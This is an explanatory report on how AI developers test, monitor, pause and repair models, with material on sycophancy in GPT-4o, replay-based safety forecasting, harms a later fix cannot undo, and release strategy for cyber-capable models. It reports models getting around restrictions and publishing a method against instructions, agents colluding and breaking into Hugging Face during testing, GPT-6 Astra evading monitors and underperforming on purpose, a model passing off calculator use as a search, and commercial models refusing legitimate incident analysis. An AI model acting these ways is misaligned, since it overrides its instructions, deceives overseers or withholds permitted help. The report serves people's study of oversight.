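A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. The developer can add or tighten one without retraining anything, but needs examples of what to block and must pay for extra computing on everything the filter checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all the work in which that model uses tools. Making a filter stricter lets fewer harmful requests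 through but blocks more harmless ones.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can remove a fault that instructions and filters only suppress, but it is the slowest repair. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully removing flattery from a model would take substantial changes to how developers build and train it. Retraining can also create new faults because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for every task, so a retrained model needs testing again.

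Banning an account takes effect at once, but the developer first needs evidence of misuse, and it may ban an innocent customer. The fault remains for everyone else, and the banned person can open a new account or move to a rival's model. A milder option is to make the model more cautious with some users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

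Pausing access to a model works even before anyone understands the fault. A rollback can too, but it requires a sound older version. Pausing immediately stops further harm from the model's use, but everyone who relies on the model loses it, including the great majority who never encountered the fault. The developer can limit the disruption by pausing only one feature or one group's access.

### Noticing takes longer than repairing

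The developers' own accounts show how long several faults lasted.

| Fault | Went live | Repair | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | Changed instructions, then rollback | 3 days to the new instructions, about 5 to the end of the rollback |
| Grok receives discarded instructions | 7 July 2025 | Bot disabled | 16 hours |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Old setting restored | 34 days |
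| Claude Code loses track of its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Corrected software | 15 days |
| Claude Code's replies are too short | 16 April 2026 | Instruction removed | 4 days |

Where the developer gave a figure, changing the product took about a day at most. Most of the remaining time went to noticing the fault, finding its cause and deciding to act. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and its own tests and staff use didn't reproduce the problems. The lower reasoning setting lasted longest because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately to make the product faster, and tried explaining it to users before reversing it.

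A programming mistake made Claude Code forgetful. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept clearing reasoning at every later step. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Delivering the fix instantly would have saved very little of the 15 days.

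Better checking before release might have prevented this bug. When engineers later asked two Claude models to review the faulty change, giving them the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that using a model in the real world is part of making it safe. It wrote in an earlier post, based on two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and other models, that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. The company calls its approach *iterative deployment*: releasing steadily more capable systems and using what it learns from each one to make the next one safer.

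OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases this on a view of how AI will develop. The company used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work a person can. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, so each system is good practice for the next. Release also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and suggests limiting those to trusted users or controlled settings.

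By July 2026 OpenAI was making a narrower and stronger argument. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mainly argues that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, because test conditions never quite match real use. Testing before release therefore has to be combined with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause the model or roll it back. The faults found become new tests, which the model has to take before more people get access.

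The claim about tests is hard to dispute, and it matches what Li and colleagues found when they sampled the failures of coding agents. But it justifies only as much use as the developer needs for learning, and only where the developer can monitor that use and step in. A launch to hundreds of millions of people needs a different justification, such as the benefit to those users. The argument also doesn't imply that tests matter less. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns.

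Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly, but that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a lot from their predecessors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts can still expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. Both objections are stronger when the harm is lasting, which is also when Gans's model of learning by use recommends smaller releases.

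### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. The company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then published a partial version, and released the full model months later. The post attributes this caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

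Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting that history. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Many security experts thanked the company for its caution at the time. He said none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

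His larger worry was about the burden of proof. He read the post as treating concerns as alarmist, and advising developers to "just keep shipping", unless there is "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, though he praised most of the rest of the post.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models and agrees with Brundage that releasing GPT-2 in stages was reasonable. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it and OpenAI could not have taken it back. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether the fears were justified while it could still withhold the full model. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is good only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. He also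 thinks the developer of a hosted model can responsibly move faster than one that publishes its model's parameters.

Brundage and Mowshowitz make the stronger argument. GPT-2 proved harmless, but that doesn't show the wait was a mistake, just as a house not burning down doesn't show that insuring it was a mistake. The wait delayed access to a fairly weak model by a few months. It should be judged by whether that delay was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2019, which the 2025 post doesn't address.

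### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into the messages. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what followed, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In late March the company released a new version of GPT-4o, known internally as GG, and then began choosing its successor from many candidates.

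OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new score reduced the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and how it took in newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own.

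The standard tests went well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving several candidate versions to a small share of users and comparing the results. People preferred a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

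The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought something was wrong. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy because HH was too eager to praise users and prolong conversations. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly raise sycophancy, although some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In both accounts, the company gave the favourable user data more weight than its testers' doubts.

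OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared a rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

More weeks of the same testing would probably not have caught the fault. The A/B test was a small staged release, but it measured how much people liked the model, and many people like flattery, so a larger trial would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy directly or to trust the people who had noticed it more. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests and promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics are good. It also planned an optional early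 trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Altman admitted that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. Going further back would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its training methods. The rollback took a day, but the retrained replacement, a less flattering default model called GPT-5, took more than three months and arrived in August.

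Psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users disliked the new model because they found it colder, and OpenAI later let them choose a friendlier personality.

Complaints exposed HH within two days because its flattery was ridiculous. GG's milder flattery was much harder to notice this way, since people who enjoy being told their idea is brilliant have no reason to report it. OpenAI could have looked for the effects itself, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of psychological distress.

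### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a general-purpose model that could work unsupervised for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During this limited, monitored use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around restrictions meant to confine it.

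Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI's safeguards evaluated one action at a time. Over hours of work, a model can take steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

In one case the model developed a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. It published the method on a public website, although its instructions were to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record-breaking entries cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the competition probably benefited. OpenAI could pause the model on its own systems, but it couldn't take back what outsiders had already learned.

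OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything it missed to be low in severity. Staff then regained limited access, and in the first several weeks OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has since been reducing needless interruptions.

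This is a good example of limited use finding a fault before wider release. It is weaker evidence that the fix will keep working, because OpenAI gave no figures, judged severity itself and replayed only situations where it already knew the model might misbehave. A few weeks is also a short time to observe a model whose faults come from persistence.

The case supports closely monitored use by a small group, but is weak evidence for public release as a way of learning. OpenAI has since applied this caution to other models. Before making GPT-6 Astra widely available to its staff as a coding agent, it required the model to pass a set of behaviour tests and then undergo a period of restricted use. It also paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new safety rules.

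### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can now learn before release some of what they would otherwise learn only afterward. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes information that identifies the users, and deletes the model's last answer in each. The unreleased model then writes a replacement. Other AI models check the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds. The company uses the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real use.

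In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used simulated deployment to predict how often models would misbehave after release. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of banned content such as hate speech rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

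The simulation's advantage over a much simpler forecast was smaller. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the simpler forecast assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but was no better overall. Where rates had changed substantially, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Those cases matter most to a developer deciding whether to release, but the developer doesn't know in advance which they are. The researchers also improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out. They finalized the revised forecasts before looking at the results, so this was a fair test of the method but not quite a forecast made before release.

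The method could find one new fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI later ran the simulation for that model and concluded that it would have exposed the behaviour before release. The company knew of no other new kind of misconduct in ChatGPT conversations over the period, so the evidence that the method finds unknown faults rests on a single, fairly common one. The method underestimated the same fault in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which they expect to be able to reduce.

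Models can often recognise a test and may behave better during one. Replayed conversations also help with this problem, which longer testing doesn't solve. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and nearly all traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and letting an unreleased model do so could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers had another AI model imitate the responses of the tools an agent uses, based on records of the original task and a copy of the code. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. It received about half as many flags for the more serious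 kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What still depends on release

Developers could once argue that they had to release a model to find faults that are common and show up in ordinary conversations, and that cheap repairs made this acceptable. Deployment Simulation weakens this argument because developers can now use computing time to find many of these faults before release.

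The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times daily. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, replaying one million gives only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30 million conversations, and the checkers would still have to recognise the failure. OpenAI therefore regards the method as an addition to tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

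Checkers may also fail to recognise a fault that a replay contains. The flattery in GPT-4o was common enough that a replay would have included thousands of examples, but the checkers would have had to treat it as a fault, and OpenAI had already discounted something its testers noticed. For misbehaviour such as deceiving the user, checkers also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

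The replay also depends on earlier releases, because its conversations come from people using the previous model. People ask for different things once a model can do more or has new tools. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in abilities, the situation in which Trager doubted iterative deployment. They also replayed only one answer per conversation, so the method doesn't show how a user and a new model influence each other over several weeks. Their ChatGPT data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

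Outsiders and new developers lack such records. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough warning. The researchers checked this only against ChatGPT, and WildChat doesn't include long tasks in which an agent uses tools. A developer launching a new kind of agent would have to collect its first records from a small, closely monitored group of users, and could then replay their sessions to test the next version.

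## AI harms that a later fix does not reach

Repairing a model changes its future answers, but it can't undo what people did because of earlier ones or recall anything that has already left the developer's servers.

| Harm | Who bears it | Does a repair stop more of it? | Does a repair undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury linked to a chatbot | Users and their families, sometimes strangers | Often, once the developer finds the cause | No |
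| Break-ins by AI agents | The companies they enter and those companies' customers | Yes, if the developer stops the agent in time | Partly, since the victim can rebuild its systems but can't make exposed data secret again |
| Criminal use of a hosted model | The criminals' targets | Only for later requests | No |
| Faults in an open-weight model | Anyone a copy harms | Not in copies that people already have | No |

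### Injury to users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide, and in 2025 his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The family's lawyers partly blame hurried testing. One of them, Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months before its May 2024 launch because the company wanted to beat Google's Gemini. In a later case, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation and also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled his safety team.

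OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. OpenAI (2025) also objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. The advice to seek help and his earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still make things worse in between, and a bad answer may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

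The claim about testing is hard to assess because, even if OpenAI did compress months of testing into a week, nobody knows what longer testing would have found. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI also instructed its models not to change or quit the conversation, and not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyers object to this too, and Edelson calls the instructions contradictory. If he is right, the fault came from a deliberate choice, and longer testing would have exposed it only if testers had tried conversations in which the two instructions conflict.

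Harms that develop slowly are hard to find in any realistic testing period. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who also died by suicide, talked with ChatGPT over three months, and two other plaintiffs developed psychosis over several months of use. A tester could simulate such conversations in much less time, but would first have to think to do it. The allegation of shortened testing, if true, is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what caused a particular death.

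The lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them would have died by suicide even if they had never used it. Finding out whether it raises or lowers the risk would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use it.

Lawsuits over chatbot harms were still at an early stage in late 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order consolidating a dozen cases in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In July, Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. A federal judge refused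 to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the developer's legal responsibility as an open question.

People who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that families of seven other victims had already sued in April because the company hadn't alerted the police about the alleged attacker. That accusation concerns what OpenAI did with information it had after release. More pre-release testing wouldn't have addressed the alleged failure, but a better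 procedure for handling dangerous users might have.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they weren't, and also of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Misleading statements may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew and doesn't have to establish why one person died.

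### Harm during the tests themselves

The states' complaints also cite an incident in which OpenAI's customers played no part. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises the two companies' later accounts. OpenAI had been testing models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. Its investigation found that a research model available only to its own staff was mainly responsible. Agents had worked together without permission, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face.

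OpenAI could stop its own agents, and Hugging Face could close the route the intruder used, but Hugging Face still had to investigate and repair the damage. Its team worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and had to establish which passwords and access keys were affected. The evidence is much firmer here than in the suicide cases because OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the intrusion. The financial cost is less clear than the sequence of events.

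Release had little to do with any of this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or internal tests.

To do harm on its own initiative, a model needs only tools and a way out of the test environment, and it can have both months before its first customer. Suicides and criminal misuse require a member of the public to be talking to the model, so withholding release is still the main barrier to those harms.

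Such incidents also complicate the choice of how long to test, because the formula for the best schedule assumes that testing only costs money and prevents harm. Suppose that each week of testing a powerful agent carries a 1 percent chance of an incident that costs outsiders $500,000. That raises the weekly cost in the worked example from $5,000 to $10,000. With a repair cost of $1,000 and harm of $20,000 per escaped fault, the best schedule drops from 36.9 weeks to 30. Isolating the test properly is better than testing less, and is worth buying if it costs under $5,000 a week. A developer that doesn't pay for incidents has no financial reason to buy that isolation.

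Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but he thinks it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

OpenAI tightened its procedures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model in training, and monitoring of everything the model does internally. It also reports that when testers told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes slipped past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra otherwise broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a model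 can evade monitors on request, developers cannot be sure the monitors will catch faults quickly.

### Misuse and information that can't be recalled

A criminal who gets help from a hosted model keeps the text it produced, perhaps a description of a flaw in a widely used program or code that exploits it. The developer can ban the account and tighten its filters so that the next request fails, but the criminal can still use, sell or post the text. Preventing further attacks then depends on a patch to the vulnerable program, which another company has to write and that company's customers have to install. The AI developer may be able to change its model within the hour, but it can't control how long the patching takes.

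Organisations often take months to repair a known software flaw. Landolt and colleagues use a survey figure of about 63 days as the average for the software sector. Attackers can meanwhile work backwards from the patch to a working attack, and the time this takes has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

Models are now good enough at this work to make the problem serious. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

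The work is also cheap. Commey cites the institute's estimates that, at advertised prices, a very long run on a practice network would cost about $85 with recent Claude Opus models and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude staff, computers and the work of getting access to a real target.

Tests like these measure ability, but they are much weaker evidence of how many real attacks have succeeded because of a model. Counts of banned accounts don't measure that either. Victims seldom learn what software an intruder used, and an attacker who got help from a model might have succeeded without it. A developer deciding how much to test for misuse therefore has to estimate the lasting harm that ability could cause, how many people are likely to try to misuse the model, and the state of the defences. Cheap repairs to the model hardly affect any of these.

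### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't apply any of the repairs described in the previous section to copies running on other people's machines. It can't monitor those copies either, so it may not learn that a fault exists. Someone using the model for crime also has a strong reason not to switch to a corrected version.

Safeguards trained into the model survive publication, but a skilled user can remove them by retraining it. Commey assumes that they stop no determined attacker but deter an illustrative 62 percent of casual misuse, while making the model somewhat less useful to defenders. He argues that a removable safeguard can still be worth including if many would-be offenders lack the skill or patience to remove it.

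Pre-release testing of an open-weight model therefore has to cover the versions other people might make from it, as well as the one the developer publishes. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested them after adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model for harmful purposes as a hostile user might.

Developers can also delay publishing a model's parameters while they study it in hosted form. GPT-2's largest version came out 264 days after OpenAI announced it, while Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could be downloaded the day they were announced. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the parameters eleven days later. At the worked example's find rate of 0.1 per week, testers would find about 15 of 100 faults in eleven days and about 98 in 264 days. Public users might find some of them faster. But a hosted period protects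 people only if the developer looks for faults during it and is willing to cancel publication.

A model's size also limits who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so most criminals and most hospitals can't use it on their own hardware. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. This barrier weakens over time because hardware gets cheaper and other developers train smaller models to imitate large ones.

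There is little evidence of realised harm from open-weight models, as with AI misuse generally, but there is good evidence that their abilities are close behind those of closed models. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model may therefore be available about half a year later in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

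### Giving defenders access first

When a developer can't recall a model's answers, it can still influence who gets them first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview early to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Mozilla repaired 271 Firefox flaws found with the model, roughly ten times as many as it had found with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI followed in September. Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the company would at first limit Astra to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities.

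Anthropic picked its partners, whereas "businesses" could include firms with no security staff and perhaps a few that criminals control. Whether a phased release helps depends on what the first users do before the wider release.

Landolt and colleagues show why a head start could matter even when defenders have the better tools. In their model, defenders need more steps to ship a patch than attackers need to build an exploit. Each side can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. A step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives these average times for a single flaw.

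| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the attacker has a working exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Giving the new model to everyone speeds up both sides, but the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. The defender is more likely than the attacker to succeed at most steps, but not by enough to make up for its longer route. If only defenders have the new model, they finish about 1.5 weeks before the attacker.

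A lead of that size isn't enough by itself, because customers take weeks to install a patch and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. When Landolt and colleagues solved the whole game with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. They also repeated the calculation many times with one flaw for four successive generations of models, varying the estimated abilities within the range of uncertainty. Some head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of the runs.

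The case for a head start is stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week of delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which an intermediate window is best. At the same cost but with a single flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. The ability estimates come from five simulated security experts that all run on the language model GPT-5.1, so their agreement may partly reflect shared errors.

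The model also treats 63 days as the time until every customer has installed a patch, but the survey figure is an average. Some customers therefore take much longer, which gives attackers more time than the model allows.

The model's most important assumption is that attackers stay a full generation behind until the developer gives them access. It leaves out stolen copies, leaks from partners and rival AI models of similar ability, any of which would shorten the head start even if the developer kept to its plans.

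### When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere

Commey builds his model around the possibility that withholding an AI model delays defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the AI model's parameters, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a foreign model of similar ability, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program often can't.

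In his baseline, determined attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. A year after the developer decides to withhold the model, 61 percent of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 percent of the defenders would. Publishing the model would therefore give a new ability to half of the defenders and 39 percent of the attackers.

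Publishing a model is not necessarily better than withholding it. People with little skill or money, who have no other way to get such a model, would gain all of its abilities at once, and some would use them to do harm. Defenders benefit only if they turn the model into working protection. Publishing may also do permanent harm, which Commey models as a one-off cost.

Commey compares keeping the model under controlled access, giving defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. In the baseline case, a head start gives the best result, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against using this figure because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

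Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8 percent when he narrowed the ranges and in 32 percent when he widened them.

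Among the 2,048 cases, controlled access was best in 25 percent of those where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 13 percent of those where they were fastest, so attackers' ability to get the same capability elsewhere does weaken the case for withholding. But the amount of casual misuse mattered more. Controlled access was best in only 2.5 percent of the cases with the least casual misuse and 38 percent of those with the most. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service has a similar model therefore doesn't address the worry about misuse by everyone else.

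Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a defender with early access puts its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

[μ/(μ + λ)]·(1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In his baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). At these rates, the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend for Mythos Preview would succeed 58 percent of the time. That would fall to 47 percent if attackers needed only five and a half months on average, the middle of the gap that the AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models. That gap is only a rough guide because it compares release dates, and attackers may need longer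 to put a new model to use.

A long head start is not enough when defenders are slow. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11 percent of the time, and no extension would raise the chance much above that. Commey therefore suggests tying the public release to progress, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a fixed date.

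The break-in at Hugging Face shows how restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. The company's team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies. This is one case, and nobody ran the same analysis with and without the refusals to measure the delay. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model of their own in reserve. Providers could also give identified emergency teams a mode with fewer refusals.

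The substitution argument is strongest for a model that rivals already match and weakest for a new model that is well ahead of them, as Mythos Preview was when Anthropic gave it to partners. The AI Security Institute's measurements suggest that withholding such a model gives defenders months rather than years, so what they accomplish in that time matters more than the restriction.

A developer also has commercial reasons both for controlling access to a model and for publishing it. Controlled access protects its subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, and publishing can undercut a rival while other people bear the harm from misuse. Outsiders can check the safety argument for giving some users early access only if the developer records how many systems those users had protected by the day everyone else got the model.

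## Whether cheap fixes or competition explain shorter AI testing

OpenAI gave testers six months to examine GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models told the Financial Times that they now got days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), a summary of the story, adds that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only two months into their work, so they would probably have missed them in a week. A person testing the o3 model called the new pace "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

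The story blamed competition, especially from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Cheap post-release fixes could have had the same effect on the schedule.

### How long outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures on how long outsiders had access to a model before its release. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

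| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
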